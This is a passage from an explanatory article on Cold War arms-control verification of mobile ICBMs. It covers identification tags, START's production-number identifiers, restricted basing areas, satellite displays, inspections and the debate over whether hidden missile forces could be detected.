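| Nonlinear junction tag, Idaho | Radio signals sent back by a network of diodes | The signal changed too much with temperature |
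| Acoustic resonance, Los Alamos | The way the object itself vibrates | Promising, but repeated readings did not match well enough |
| Cornerstone chip, Livermore | An encrypted electronic identity, with a sensor for tampering | Designed but not yet in production when the contractor reviewed it |

False rejections are a serious fault in a treaty tag because they make an honest owner look like a cheat. If a tag reader wrongly rejected one genuine tag in 100, a team that checked 200 missiles a year would report about two false violations annually. A cheater could also exploit frequent false alarms, since nobody would pay much attention to a real alarm.

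The two accounts differ on how far the programme got. Fuller recalls that the interagency group in charge accepted the improved particle tag and the ultrasonic tag in 1991–92, and that the Defense Department made both ready for deployment. Hill and colleagues report that Pacific Northwest recommended shelving the ultrasonic tag after the tests, so the Defense Nuclear Agency never developed an industrial version. Their report is probably more reliable on the state of the equipment, because the company that tested it wrote the report soon afterwards. In both accounts, the particle tag was usable, or nearly so, by 1992.

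### A production number

START used none of these tags. The US State Department's *Annex 6 Procedures Relating to Unique Identifiers* defines a unique identifier as a "non-repeating alpha-numeric production number, or a copy thereof", which the inspected country applies "using its own technology". Russia therefore numbered its own missiles, and American inspectors read the numbers.

Where the number goes depends on the missile's age and how its owner stores it. A canistered missile that existed when the two countries signed the treaty in July 1991 has a number only on its canister. One that left the factory later has a number on the canister and another on the first stage. The owner must report the two as a pair and may not change them. Missiles kept without canisters, as American ones would have been, have the number on the first stage.

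Each country gave the other the identifying number of every ICBM it had for mobile launchers. Before a new missile left a monitored plant, the owner had to tell the inspectors at the gate its number. At Votkinsk, according to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, each SS-25 and newer SS-27 left with an inscribed identifier for the American monitors. The monitors still measured and looked at the canisters, but START did not let them use X-rays. The Americans could start a record for each missile at the gate and add to it whenever they came across the missile again.

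Inspectors could read the numbers during the first inspections of declared sites, during later checks of the declared data, after exercises, and when the owner destroyed missiles. An escort pointed out where to look. If the number was out of sight, the owner had to copy it onto a part of the canister or first stage that inspectors could see. If a missile was kept in a canister, inspectors could read the number on its first stage only if it was visible without opening the canister, or if the owner had taken the missile out to destroy it.

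Inspectors needed to read only some of the numbers at a base. Woolf's chapter in Podvig points out that checking a selection would discourage the owner from bringing in extra missiles, because any of them might be in the selection. The chapter also describes START as requiring numbers on mobile launchers, but Annex 6 covers only the missiles. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* notes that New START later required identifiers on missiles, launchers and bombers.

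These numbers met only some of the requirements for a tag. The list of reported numbers served the same purpose as a fixed supply of tags. The owner could inscribe any number it liked, but an inspector who read a number not on the list had found a violation. The bond between number and missile was much weaker, especially for older missiles with a number only on the canister, and there was no physical test of authenticity. Fuller remarks that the treaty avoided the question of how to inspect the identifiers by giving inspectors only a right to "read the data from" them.

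A mark that a country puts on its own missiles helps an inspector only if the inspector already believes that country, as a minor dispute over American missiles showed. The Minuteman II and Minuteman III had the same first stage, so Russian inspectors could not tell them apart. The United States put a permanent decal with the Roman numeral II or III on each one, according to the US State Department's *Attachment to the Statement by the United States Representative* (1995), and later put similar decals on the 26 first stages it still had from the older Minuteman I. In 1996 the American delegation complained that Russia was nevertheless treating a Minuteman I as a Minuteman III. The distinction made no difference under START, which did not limit spare missiles of either type.

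### Why the simpler system won

Neither government appears to have published its reasons for choosing production numbers. Fuller represented the Energy Department in the group that assessed the tags, but says he did not know the strategy behind the final decision. He thinks it plausible that one or both governments found the laboratory tags too complicated or too intrusive, and also plausible that "US political expediency ruled the day".

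The negotiators may also have left the tags out of START because they were not finished in time. According to Hill and colleagues, none was ready for production in 1989. The improved particle tag had its second operational test in April 1992, about nine months after the two presidents signed the treaty. To require that tag, the negotiators would have had to delay START or sign a treaty that depended on unfinished equipment.

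Intrusiveness is also a plausible reason. To use the particle tag, the owner would have had to accept a foreign coating on a rocket motor it might one day need to fire, and let foreign inspectors hold an electronic reader against it. The ultrasonic tag recorded echoes from inside the motor case. American officials would have had to consider the same procedures on American missiles, and Fuller recalls that policymakers paid close attention to how tagging might affect the missiles and what else an inspector might learn.

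Fetter and Garwin had warned that tags could lead to endless technical argument, and advised introducing such complications only if an agreement would be impossible without them. START was possible without tags, so by their test the plain number was a defensible choice. But it gave up protection against an owner willing to switch missiles or falsify numbers.

### A second missile in the same canister

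Suppose canister 417 leaves the factory with a legal missile inside. At a secret workshop, technicians take the missile out and hide it. They send the canister back to the factory for repair, empty or with a dummy inside, and it leaves again with another missile. By repeating the trip, the owner could deliver several missiles to the workshop under one number.

To prevent this, Fetter and Garwin proposed that the owner take missiles out of their canisters only at designated repair depots with inspectors at the gate. A seal on the canister, or a sensor that measured sound waves inside it, would show whether anyone had opened it elsewhere. They also described wrapping the canister in a mesh made from one continuous optical fibre, an idea they credited to Richard L. Garwin (the co-author is Thomas Garwin). Technicians could reach small parts through the mesh for repairs but could not remove the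 missile without cutting the fibre and interrupting the light in it.

START had no such seals, but its inspectors kept records at the gate. If canister 417 left Votkinsk twice, they would read the same number twice and could ask when and why the canister had returned. The treaty's elimination procedures also applied to canisters, according to *START I -- Article by Article Legal Analysis*, so an owner that retired a missile could not simply reuse its numbered canister for another.

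A switch away from the factory would be harder to catch. The owner could put a secretly built missile into canister 417 and hide the original in an unnumbered canister. Inspectors at the base would read 417 and find it on their list. For missiles made after July 1991, the number on the first stage would no longer match the one on the canister, but inspectors might not see the first-stage number until the missile was about to be destroyed. The owner could plan ahead and put the original back before then. Older missiles had no second number to compare.

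### Two missiles with the same number

An owner that applies its own numbers can easily apply one of them twice. The inspectors would find each copy on their list, so they would have to see both missiles to discover the forgery. This makes cheating much safer for the owner. Suppose it has 30 illegal missiles, and inspectors read the numbers of a random 10 per cent of all its missiles within a short period. If the illegal missiles had no numbers, the chance of finding at least one would be:

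1 − 0.90³⁰ ≈ 0.96

If each of the 30 carried the number of a different legal missile, the inspectors would have to read both missiles in at least one pair. The chance of reading both in any given pair is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent, so the overall chance would be:

1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.26

To raise that to 94 per cent, they would have to read 30 per cent of the missiles instead of 10. They would also have to be sure that a missile had not moved from the first place to the second between readings.

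START's data exchange made up for much of this weakness. The owner had to report movements between declared sites, and inspectors could check whether the missiles at a base were the ones expected there. If missile 417 belonged at one base and inspectors read its number at another, that single reading would reveal the discrepancy. An owner with two missiles numbered 417 would therefore have to keep both at the same base and hide one whenever inspectors came, or keep one away from declared sites.

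Nobody could reproduce the random patterns of the laboratory tags. Pacific Northwest also had a less intrusive way to protect a printed number. A microscope and video camera recorded the label's tiny surface features so that inspectors could compare them with an earlier picture. Hill and colleagues thought this might work for taking an inventory, but the inspector had to compare the pictures by eye, and some differences were very subtle.

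The Buddy Tag, another Sandia idea from the early 1990s, would be kept separate from the weapon, with one tag for each permitted item. During a short-notice inspection, the owner would have to produce one tag for every item at the site, so a site with 12 items and 11 tags would be in violation. The system would work only if the owner could not rush in a spare tag from another site after the inspectors announced their visit. Deland, Glaser and colleagues later revived the idea for counting warheads.

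### Missiles that never come near an inspector

Fetter and Garwin accepted that tags cannot reveal a missile that stays in a secret depot, but argued that tags would still make such a missile more expensive to keep. If inspectors checked tags at the entrances to all known repair, storage and test sites, the owner could not take an untagged missile to any of them. The owner would need a second, secret set of workshops and depots, with staff who knew that their country was breaking the treaty. Limiting the number of people trained to operate the missiles would make this even harder.

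Numbering also reduces what the owner of hidden missiles can gain from flight tests. Under START, the owner could give a hidden missile the number of a legal one and fire it in a permitted test. It would learn whether its hidden missiles worked, but the number would come off the list after the launch, and the owner could no longer show the legal missile to inspectors.

Fetter and Garwin suggested catching hidden missiles on the road with tags that recorded their own movements. If a satellite photographed a missile on a highway, the owner would later have to produce a tag that had been there at the time. The recorded positions would be little use for targeting as long as the missiles moved unpredictably. But an error in a tag's navigation could make a legal missile look illegal, and a careful cheater would keep its missiles out of sight of satellites. Fetter and Garwin thought that monitors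 would probably have to depend on an accident, such as a crash involving a train carrying a secret missile.

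## Confining launchers and showing them to satellites

Inspectors can read a missile's number only up close, and a missile truck can drive far away from them. START therefore restricted where each launcher could be based and when it could leave. It also let each side ask the other to move launchers into the open, where satellites could count them.

### Small bases in large territories

Every road-mobile launcher in service was based in a restricted area of no more than five square kilometres. A restricted area could hold up to ten launchers, all for the same type of missile. Each restricted area lay inside a deployment area of up to 125,000 square kilometres, almost the size of England, where the launchers could drive around for training. Each deployment area could contain only one missile base, but a base could have several restricted areas.

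Because each restricted area was much smaller than the ground its launchers could move to, the launchers were easier to count but still not easy to hit. A satellite photograph could cover a whole restricted area, while an enemy trying to destroy launchers that had already left might have to search 25,000 times as much ground.

START also limited the capacity of the fixed shelters in a restricted area to the number of launchers the owner had declared there. If the owner declared nine, a tenth would have to stand outside unless one of the nine was away.

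Missile trains were based in rail garrisons. Each side could have up to seven garrisons, each with up to five parking sites that held one train apiece. Soviet missile trains carried three launchers, so seven full garrisons would have held 105 launchers, just under the 110 SS-24s that START's warhead ceiling permitted. All trains with the same type of missile had to have the same arrangement of cars, which made an extra launcher car easier to notice. After a side closed a garrison, it could not keep railcars there that satellites might mistake for launchers.

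| Rule | Launchers on trucks | Launchers on trains |
|---|---|---|
| Home base | Restricted area of up to 5 square km | Rail garrison, with all track within 20 km of its entrances |
| Most allowed at one base area | 10 launchers | 5 trains |
| Shelters | Room for no more launchers than declared | No more than one for each declared train |
| Share that could be relocating at once | 15%, or five launchers if that was more | 20%, or five launchers if that was more |
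| Share that could be out on routine movements at once | No limit | 50% |
| Notice of routine movements | None | 24 hours before leaving and within 24 hours of returning |

A relocation was a move to another base or facility and could take up to 25 days. According to the US State Department's *START Treaty Notification Protocol*, the owner had to announce it at least 24 hours before the launcher left. Within 48 hours of the launcher's arrival, the owner had to report the missile's number. If a road launcher had travelled outside its deployment area, the owner also had to report at least one of its locations for every four days.

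Routine movements by road needed no notice, even though they were the hardest to follow by satellite. This was probably because notice of every drive would have revealed to American targeting officers which garages were empty. Trains were confined to railway lines, so their owner had less to lose by giving notice.

### Opening the garages

The INF Treaty introduced displays because of a gap in its inspections. As Woolf's chapter in Podvig explains, inspectors could visit only the facilities that the treaty listed. These included former SS-20 bases, even after the Soviets had closed them or converted them for the SS-25, but not bases that had only ever housed SS-25s. Since the two kinds of base looked alike, the Soviets could have kept SS-20s in garages at the unlisted bases, where American inspectors had no right to go.

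Article XII of the INF Treaty therefore let the United States request a display at one of these SS-25 bases up to six times a year. Within six hours of a request, the Soviets had to open the roofs of all the launcher garages at the base and drive out every launcher with its missile. The launchers then stayed in the open until 12 hours after the request. This right lasted no more than three years, so it ended by June 1991. START's displays could not begin until the treaty entered into force in 1994.

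Under START, the requesting side named a base and the restricted areas it wanted to see. The owner had 12 hours to open the garage roofs and move the launchers next to their garages or halfway out of them. Everything stayed in place until 18 hours after the request, which gave satellites at least six hours to take pictures. The requesting side could time its request so that those six hours fell in daylight and included a pass by one of its satellites, but clouds could still spoil the photographs. For a rail display, crews pulled the whole train out of its shelter. One request could cover up to eight parking sites, with no more than two in any garrison.

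Each side could make up to seven requests for displays a year, including displays of bombers, and no more than two could be for the same road-mobile base. The owner could cancel a display because of circumstances beyond its control, such as a severe storm, but it had to give the reason, and the cancelled request did not count towards the seven.

A single request could cover no more than 10 per cent of the owner's road-mobile launchers. If Russia had 300, the United States could see up to 30 at a time, or 210 over a year if it used all seven requests on different launchers. The displays were therefore spot checks and could not provide a complete count.

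The 10 per cent rule also affected what the United States could prove with a photograph. Suppose a base has 27 declared launchers in three restricted areas. The United States asks to see all three, and its satellites count 27 launchers. If they also photograph another launcher in the forest 80 km away during the display, it is hard to explain. It might be relocating from another base, but then the Americans should already have received notice. It might also be a spare in transit. The owner did not have to report a spare's journey until 48 hours after it ended, and the journey could last 30 days, so American analysts might wait a month before they knew whether they had found a violation.

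Now suppose the base has 36 declared launchers in four areas, with nine in each. The United States can ask for only three areas to be displayed, because all four would exceed the limit of 30 launchers. The nine launchers from the fourth area may legally be anywhere in the deployment area. Satellites would have to find ten launchers outside the three displayed areas to show that the base had more than its declared 36.

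An owner with extra launchers also had up to 12 hours to drive them away, so a careful cheater could pass. Launchers already out on routine movements did not have to come back, so a display with fewer launchers than declared did not show that anything was wrong.

Displays still made a hidden force harder to operate. Crews of illegal launchers could not settle into the garages of a legal base because they might have to leave at any hour. They would then be driving on nearby roads when American analysts had the most reason to examine pictures of the base. New START later dropped the displays.

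### Exercises and crises

Undeclared launchers could most easily mix with legal ones during an exercise, so START limited each side to two exercise dispersals in any two calendar years, each lasting at most 30 days. Woolf's chapter describes notices before and after an exercise, but the protocol was more lenient and let the launchers' owner report the start up to 18 hours after it happened. For most of a day, American analysts could see launchers leaving several bases without knowing whether this was an exercise or preparation for war.

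The owner had to report the end of an exercise within eight hours and state how many launchers had not returned to each restricted area. It also had to give the location of any missing road launcher, and the reason it was there, unless it was going to take inspectors to see it. American inspectors could then visit a base and check the total. If a base had 36 declared launchers and three had broken down on the way home, the inspectors should find 33. If they found 34, the base had one too many:

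34 at the base + 3 still away = 37

This made it risky for an undeclared launcher to follow the legal ones home, although it could still slip away to its own hiding place before the exercise ended. When START was new, Brigadier General Gregory Govan of the On-Site Inspection Agency said at a Pentagon briefing that the inspections tied to exercises were part of a "very, very robust regime". He thought that these inspections, the declared data and American satellites together gave a very good idea of whether the declarations were accurate. His agency carried out the inspections, so he had some interest in praising them, and they did not yet have a long record.

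The United States could not inspect a base or request a display there while the base was taking part in an exercise. As a result, Woolf points out, it could not use an inspection to interrupt an exercise it suspected was a cover for cheating. In return, Russia could not begin an exercise from a base that American inspectors had already chosen for a check of its declared data, so it could not escape an inspection by announcing an exercise.

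The rules for a crisis were much looser. In an operational dispersal, either side could send out its mobile missiles, submarines and bombers as often and for as long as it wanted, and could suspend inspections, displays and most notices while the dispersal lasted. Neither government would have agreed to leave its missiles in known garages when it feared an attack. The Heritage Foundation's *New START* notes that the other side could request more displays after a dispersal. The treaty allowed two, within 30 days of the dispersal's end.

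A government could have brought hidden launchers into service under cover of an operational dispersal, but this would have been a conspicuous way to cheat. The dispersal counted as including all the country's strategic forces, and the other side would have been on alert from the start.

### An hour to leave

The main routine check on the declared numbers was the data-update inspection. The two sides exchanged complete data every six months, and each could carry out 15 of these inspections a year. Under the US State Department's *START Treaty Inspection Protocol*, inspectors named their destination only after reaching a designated arrival airport in the country. At the base, an escort had to show them that each shelter contained the declared launcher and no other treaty-limited item, or that it was empty. The inspectors could also read numbers on missiles.

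The weak point was the one-hour window that Woolf describes, in which crews could still legally drive launchers away. The treaty barred them from starting an exercise during that hour, so they were probably using their right to make routine movements. A launcher that left its restricted area immediately at 30 km an hour could be anywhere in a circle of about 2,800 square kilometres by the end of the hour, while the restricted area itself covered at most five square kilometres. Missile trains could not leave this way because their owner had to announce routine movements a day ahead.

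In her memoir, Gottemoeller described the frustrated exchanges in the joint commission about these departures. American inspectors could travel thousands of kilometres to check a base and find its launchers gone, though Russia was not breaking the treaty. Woolf adds that satellites could detect the launchers leaving, and that if a country kept sending launchers out like this, the other side would start to doubt its commitment to the agreement.

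Inspectors at an empty base could confirm that no extra launchers had stayed behind, but they could not count the ones that had left, which might have included an illegal launcher. The negotiators had planned for empty bases in the case of warhead inspections, which checked how many warheads a missile carried. If an escort told the inspectors before they set out that all of a mobile base's restricted areas were empty, they had an hour to decide whether to go anyway, choose another site associated with the same airport, or fly home without losing one of their ten warhead inspections for the year.

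Banning departures from a base as soon as inspectors named it would have stopped the practice. But American targeting officers would then have known that the launchers at the base would stay there for the next several hours. Russia therefore had some reason to resist a ban, although it would have affected only one base at a time and most of the Russian force could have kept moving.

The inspectors' rights also depended on maps. If a facility had several separate parts, the roads between them were not part of the inspection site, and inspectors could not examine a vehicle on one of these roads until it drove into the site. Woolf describes a case in which the two governments found that a connecting road was missing from a facility's map. Every trip along it with a treaty-limited item was technically an unreported movement, so they settled the matter by redrawing the map.

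START also provided for suspect-site inspections to check that nobody was secretly assembling mobile ICBMs or their first stages. Woolf explains that these inspections applied to a few selected facilities that had supported similar missiles in the past. Despite the name, inspectors could not use them to visit a forest or warehouse that had aroused suspicion. Each one counted toward the limit of 15 data-update inspections.

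### The MX and its empty shelters

The United States had once planned a different way to make missiles easy to count but hard to find. In September 1979 President Jimmy Carter approved a scheme to hide 200 MX missiles among 4,600 concrete shelters in Nevada and Utah. Each missile would have its own group of 23 shelters. A closed transporter would visit the shelters in turn and leave the missile at one of them, so that Soviet satellites could not see which one held it.

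The shelters would have removable roof panels. If crews opened every shelter in a group, satellite images should show one missile and 22 empty shelters. The crews would then close the roofs and move the missile around again. The Soviet Union would have an accurate count for that group but would soon no longer know where the missile was.

The obvious way to cheat would have been to put extra missiles in the empty shelters. Suppose the United States had hidden a second missile in 20 of the 200 groups, and it opened ten groups that the Soviets had picked at random. The chance of finding at least one extra missile would be:

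1 − (180/200 × 179/199 × … × 171/191) ≈ 0.66

The Soviets would have to insist on seeing all 23 shelters in a group at the same time. Otherwise the Americans could move the extra missile from one shelter to another as the roofs opened.

START's approach to shelters was almost the opposite of the MX plan's. The MX plan needed 22 spare shelters for every missile, and the American government could have filled them quickly if it had a hidden stock of missiles. START allowed no spare shelters in a restricted area, so even a photograph of closed garages set an upper limit on the number of launchers inside. Russian missiles did not need spare shelters because they relied on open country for protection.

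In its 1981 review of the MX plan for Congress, the Office of Technology Assessment stressed that the missiles would survive only if their locations stayed secret and there were more shelters than the Soviets could attack. An empty transporter had to look, sound and weigh the same as a loaded one. If the Soviets learned to tell them apart, they could aim at 200 shelters instead of 4,600. They could also build more warheads, and with 2,300 perfectly reliable ones they could destroy half the shelters and, on average, 100 missiles. By September 1990, their ICBMs and submarine missiles were counted as carrying enough warheads to aim two at every shelter. The construction would also have disrupted a large part of Nevada and Utah. President Ronald Reagan abandoned the plan in October 1981.

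Opening the shelters could have shown that a group contained only one missile, but not that the United States had no others hidden in a warehouse in another state. START's displays had the same limit. The Americans could request displays only in restricted areas that Russia had declared, so Russia would never have to show a launcher hidden in a forest a thousand kilometres from the nearest base.

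## Judging whether a hidden force would be found

American officials asked whether monitors would find a violation large enough to matter in a war, and whether they would find it in time for the United States to respond. They accepted that an undeclared Soviet launcher in a forest might escape every inspection and display that the treaties provided.

Paul Nitze stated this test in a December 1987 speech, saying the INF treaty had the measures needed "to detect any militarily significant noncompliance in time for us to respond appropriately". President Carter's officials had asked for "adequate" verification and, according to the Congressional Research Service, expressed it in levels of confidence from high to very low. The Reagan administration preferred the word "effective", which Dewey considered a stricter standard with more emphasis on inspection, though neither standard meant that monitors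 would find everything.

The time available to detect cheating depends on which missile the cheater builds. Suppose 300 extra warheads would matter. A secret plant making 50 single-warhead SS-25s a year would need six years to supply them. If it made SS-24s at the same rate, with ten warheads each, it would need only 30 missiles, which would take about seven months. If analysts took 18 months to notice the plant, as they had with the Krasnoyarsk radar, they would find it well before it had made enough SS-25s, but too late if it was making SS-24s.

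The United States also needed the means to respond to Soviet cheating. The Office of Technology Assessment suggested continuing weapons research that the treaty allowed and keeping factories able to build beyond the treaty's limits. It also suggested deploying mobile missiles that could survive a large first strike, so that the Soviets would gain less from cheating.

### How many hidden missiles would matter

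Under START each side could have 6,000 counted warheads, so 300 hidden ones would add 5 per cent. The Federation of American Scientists (1990) estimated that each arsenal would still have the destructive power of about 50,000 Hiroshima bombs, and that 1 per cent of this could destroy either country as a modern state. The organisation was arguing for deeper cuts, so it had a reason to stress how much would be left. But 300 extra warheads would look unimportant even if the estimate were much lower. The hidden warheads could not destroy American submarines at sea, because nobody would know where to aim them.

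A Soviet planner could also add weapons legally. START could leave 1,440 bomber-carried cruise missiles uncounted, nearly five times the 300 hidden warheads. Because bombers are slow, these missiles were an imperfect substitute for a hidden mobile force, but they reduced the incentive to build one.

The same hidden force would matter far more if the legal arsenals were small. An extra 500 warheads would add 8 per cent to an arsenal of 6,000, 50 per cent to one of 1,000, and 500 per cent to one of 100. The Reagan administration considered the extreme case, eliminating all Soviet and American ballistic missiles by 1996. With *Memorandum From Acting Director of Central Intelligence Gates to the President’s Assistant*, Robert Gates sent the White House an intelligence paper on the idea. The paper predicted that a Soviet cheater would aim hidden missiles at American command centres, bomber airfields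 and ports. These missiles could arrive within 30 minutes, and the United States could respond only with bombers and cruise missiles. Under START, the Soviets could hit the same targets with legal missiles.

The INF Treaty banned the SS-20 but left large arsenals of other weapons in place. Nitze noted that NATO would still have about 4,000 nuclear warheads in Europe, and the Soviets could aim SS-25s at the SS-20's targets. Hidden SS-20s would have been a serious breach but would not have given the Soviets a monopoly on anything.

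Nobody set a threshold for how many covertly deployed missiles would be militarily significant. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, the Joint Chiefs of Staff declined to give one in 1992 and said instead that the other side had little military incentive to cheat. The committee would have preferred them to name types and levels of cheating, ideally before the intelligence agencies published their scenarios. It had a good point, because without a number nobody could show that the monitoring had fallen short. The committee also warned that governments sometimes violate treaties for reasons that make little military sense to Americans.

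### The case for detection

Defenders of the treaties argued that a hidden force could not consist of missiles alone. According to *Verifying START*, a 1990 article in the Arms Control Association's journal, a large ICBM force needs command and control, deployment, maintenance and testing facilities. It also needs launchers, stores and trained crews. A force that must strike airfields on the first day of a war clearly needs all of these. A reserve for use some weeks later could manage with less, since its owner could assemble crews and equipment after the fighting began.

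All this activity leaves traces. Trucks wear tracks in the ground, crews use radios, and guards talk, but analysts still have to recognise what they see. Gates's paper considered 100 to 200 illegal ICBMs on road launchers and concluded that American intelligence might detect some of the activity but could not confidently identify it as an illegal deployment. If the owner dispersed the force and kept it at reduced readiness, the signs might be "quite subtle and nonunique". This judgment was made with the SS-16 dispute in mind. That dispute concerned about 50 missiles at a test range the United States watched regularly, and analysts never settled it.

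Defenders then relied on the treaty to keep hidden missiles away from legal facilities. Inspectors at the factory gate would see an extra missile leave, a missile without a listed number could not safely enter a declared depot, and an extra launcher at a declared base might have to leave before a display. This separation works well for buildings and equipment but badly for people, because a crew under START could train openly on legal missiles for five years and then transfer to a hidden unit. Under the INF Treaty, by contrast, nobody could legally train on an SS-20 once the last ones were gone.

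If the cheater cannot use the legal facilities, it must build a second set. According to *Verifying START*, the infrastructure for even a few hundred illegal mobile warheads "would surely be detected". Gates's analysts were much less confident. For planning purposes, they thought it prudent to assume that the Soviets might hide these forces under a complete ban:

| Hidden force | Launchers to assume | Warheads per missile | Warheads on the launchers |
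|---|---|---|---|
| Road-mobile | 100–200 | Possibly 3 | 300–600 |
| Rail-mobile | About 50 | 10 | About 500 |

The analysts thought ten rail launchers would be difficult to detect but about 100 could probably be found. They warned that the analysis behind all these figures was too thin to support any confidence in them.

The disagreement comes partly from dates and definitions. Gates sent his paper before the INF Treaty put inspectors in the Soviet Union, and his analysts assumed a force that was not fully ready. The 1990 article was about missiles that the owner maintained and operated. Even so, "surely" was too strong. The intelligence paper concerned a complete ban, and Gates's analysts thought that missiles above a permitted number, which START's monitors had to find, would probably be harder to detect than banned missiles.

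### A secret plant and a hidden base

To see how the measures worked together, suppose the Soviet Union had survived and, with START in force, had decided to build 30 extra SS-24s carrying 300 warheads in total. It plans to assemble them over two years in a converted factory and keep them on ten trains at a hidden base.

American inspectors can count the missiles leaving the legal assembly plant, so the cheater has to use a secret one. The secret plant needs 90 rocket motors, one for each stage. Motors are probably the hardest part to make in secret, but the cheater can get them from a legal motor factory, which has no inspectors at its gate. During the negotiations the Americans had pressed for inspectors at these factories and an account of every motor. The Soviets resisted, and the United States dropped the demand in return for Soviet concessions on the American B-1 and B-2 bombers. The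 Senate committee thought monitoring the motor factories might have greatly improved confidence about undeclared mobile missiles.

Once the motors arrive, the Americans might notice unusual security or heavy deliveries at the converted factory. They could ask for a special access visit, which START let them request at any facility. The Soviets could take time to prepare the site, negotiate what the visitors would see, offer another way to settle the concern, or refuse. If they refused, the Americans would be more suspicious but would have no proof.

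| Step | What might reveal it | What would help the cheater |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain 90 rocket motors | Satellites; informants | No inspectors at motor factories' gates |
| Assemble 30 missiles | Deliveries; informants; a special access visit | An ordinary-looking building; the right to refuse a visit |
| Build 30 launcher railcars | Satellites; informants | No permanent inspectors at launcher plants |
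| Move the missiles to the base | Satellites; a railway accident | Closed railcars; no inspectors along the line |
| Store and guard the force | Fences, guards and warhead security | No routine inspections or displays at undeclared bases |
| Train crews and communicate | Radio intercepts; sightings of trains | Crews who have served on legal SS-24s |
| Maintain and repair missiles | A second repair shop; supplies of parts | Legal test flights that reveal faults in the design |

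The middle column omits the numbers on missiles because inspectors would never get close enough to the hidden missiles to read them. The numbers help only indirectly, as do the gate at the legal plant and the displays at legal bases. To expose the hidden force, the treaty would have to rely mostly on satellites, intercepts and informants.

The chances can add up even if each is modest. Suppose that each of the seven steps has a 20 per cent chance of leaving a trace that analysts notice and understand. The chance that at least one step gives the project away is:

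1 − 0.80⁷ ≈ 0.79

A government that only hides finished missiles might need just two of these steps, moving and guarding them. The next table also covers the case where analysts understand only half of the traces they notice, which would reduce the chance at each step to 10 per cent.

| Chance at each step | New plant and base, seven steps | Hiding finished missiles, two steps |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 79% | 36% |
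| 10% | 52% | 19% |

These percentages are invented, and the steps would not be independent, because a security service that can hide the motor deliveries can probably hide activity at the base too. But the comparison shows why the defenders' argument is strongest against new production and ready forces, and why missiles in storage were the greater worry.

### The critics and the replies

Critics complained that inspectors would look where the Soviets told them to look. A January 1988 opinion article in the CIA file questioned the value of diligently inspecting agreed sites while Moscow might be cheating elsewhere. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci agreed that a strategic treaty would need inspections of any suspect site. START let each side refuse such inspections, partly because American officials wanted to protect their own factories and laboratories. Defenders could reply that inspectors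 at declared sites would deny a cheater legal cover, and that intelligence agencies would watch the rest of the country.

The history of undeclared weapons programmes gives that reply limited support. Ifft (2014), in *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions*, recalls that a dissident group revealed Iran's undeclared uranium enrichment and that a deadly leak exposed illegal Soviet anthrax production. Outsiders learned of both programmes, but not through routine inspections. The Soviet biological weapons programme also led the Senate committee to worry in 1992 that the military might be able to keep up a START violation too, perhaps against the wishes of Russia's civilian leaders.

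The objection about stored missiles was harder to answer. According to Gates's paper, American intelligence had "low or very low confidence" of finding missiles stored at undeclared locations, even with fairly comprehensive inspections. The Soviets could stockpile up to several hundred without much risk. Requiring them to destroy a missile with every launcher would not have solved this. According to the staff paper that Scowcroft sent to Bush, the CIA director believed such a rule would have a negligible effect on monitoring Soviet spares.

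Defenders fell back on the argument that missiles decay if they aren't tested. Gates's analysts accepted this for a complete ban, although they thought permitted space launches might provide some of the same data as missile tests. START allowed tests, so there defenders could say only that a country hiding missiles would still need launchers, and that a few hundred extra warheads would matter little when each side had thousands. The need for launchers gave monitors something to look for, but the size of the arsenals only made it less dangerous to miss the hidden missiles.

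Dewey doubted that detection would lead to action, arguing that Moscow had faced almost no penalty for past violations. Complaints to the Standing Consultative Commission, where the two sides discussed compliance, had achieved little, and trade and arms talks had continued. The Los Angeles Times' *To Catch a Treaty Cheater* replied that the Soviet record was better than critics claimed. It quoted Lieutenant General John Chain, who had told senators in 1985 that the Soviets "have complied with the large majority of the treaties".

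Dewey was asking what Washington would do when the Soviets cheated, while Chain's testimony bears on how often they did. The critics had the stronger argument on Dewey's question. Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's former defense secretary, supported the INF Treaty but agreed with Helms that the United States needed specific plans for responding to violations. General Bernard Rogers, the former NATO commander, wanted the treaty to include language about withdrawing if the Soviets cheated. More than 25 years later, Ifft still considered the response to violations probably the weakest part of verification.

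They also warned against treating a lack of evidence as proof of compliance. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence had acknowledged in its findings on SALT II that American monitoring had sometimes underestimated how fast the Soviets were deploying weapons. Reason's *Trust But Verify* criticized the Pentagon for publishing exact SS-20 figures without a range of uncertainty, but it went too far in claiming that Americans did not know the missile existed.

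But a lack of evidence is worth something if monitors had a good chance of finding evidence. Suppose an analyst begins with a 20 per cent suspicion that a hidden force exists, and monitors then find nothing. If they had a 79 per cent chance of finding such a force, the suspicion should fall to about 5 per cent:

(0.20 × 0.21) ÷ (0.20 × 0.21 + 0.80) ≈ 0.05

If they had only a 19 per cent chance, it should fall to about 17 per cent, hardly less than before. Years without a discovery would therefore be stronger evidence against secret factories than against missiles in warehouses. Analysts can also make the opposite mistake and keep suspecting a hidden force that does not exist. Ifft points out how long it took to convince people that Iraq had no Scud missiles left, although inspectors there had unlimited access.

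### What the Senate heard

Much of the intelligence testimony on the INF Treaty is still secret. The CIA has withheld 178 pages that followed the cover sheet of a February 1988 statement for the Senate intelligence committee. *The INF Treaty Monitoring and Verification Capabilities*, which the U.S. Senate published in April 1988, is only nine pages long.

Gates's earlier paper put the number of non-deployed SS-20s between about 175 and 525, and the agencies disagreed about the figure. Adding one missile for each of the 441 launchers gives a total of 616 to 966. The Soviets declared 650, near the bottom of that range. The higher estimates required storage sites that American intelligence had not identified, which the paper called "a real possibility".

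In public, Weinberger defended the treaty but told Helms that he did not know whether the Soviets had the extra missiles, and that nobody had claimed verification was perfect. Both men expected the Soviets to cheat. James Schlesinger, another former defense secretary, supported the treaty but warned against using its verification measures as a precedent for long-range weapons. The Senate approved the treaty by 93 votes to 5 on 27 May.

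In 1992 the Senate heard a more detailed account of START. The intelligence agencies were confident that they could monitor most of the treaty well. They had doubts about spare mobile missiles, and less than high confidence about how many warheads some missiles carried. The committee noted that the National Intelligence Estimate set out disagreements between agencies on some major issues.

The administration nevertheless called the treaty as a whole "effectively verifiable". It relied heavily on the judgement that the former Soviet states could not organise a sophisticated cheating programme and had little reason to try. Gates, by then CIA director, cited economic disruption, weaker military leaders and a more aggressive press. The Joint Staff added that gaps in monitoring posed little military risk.

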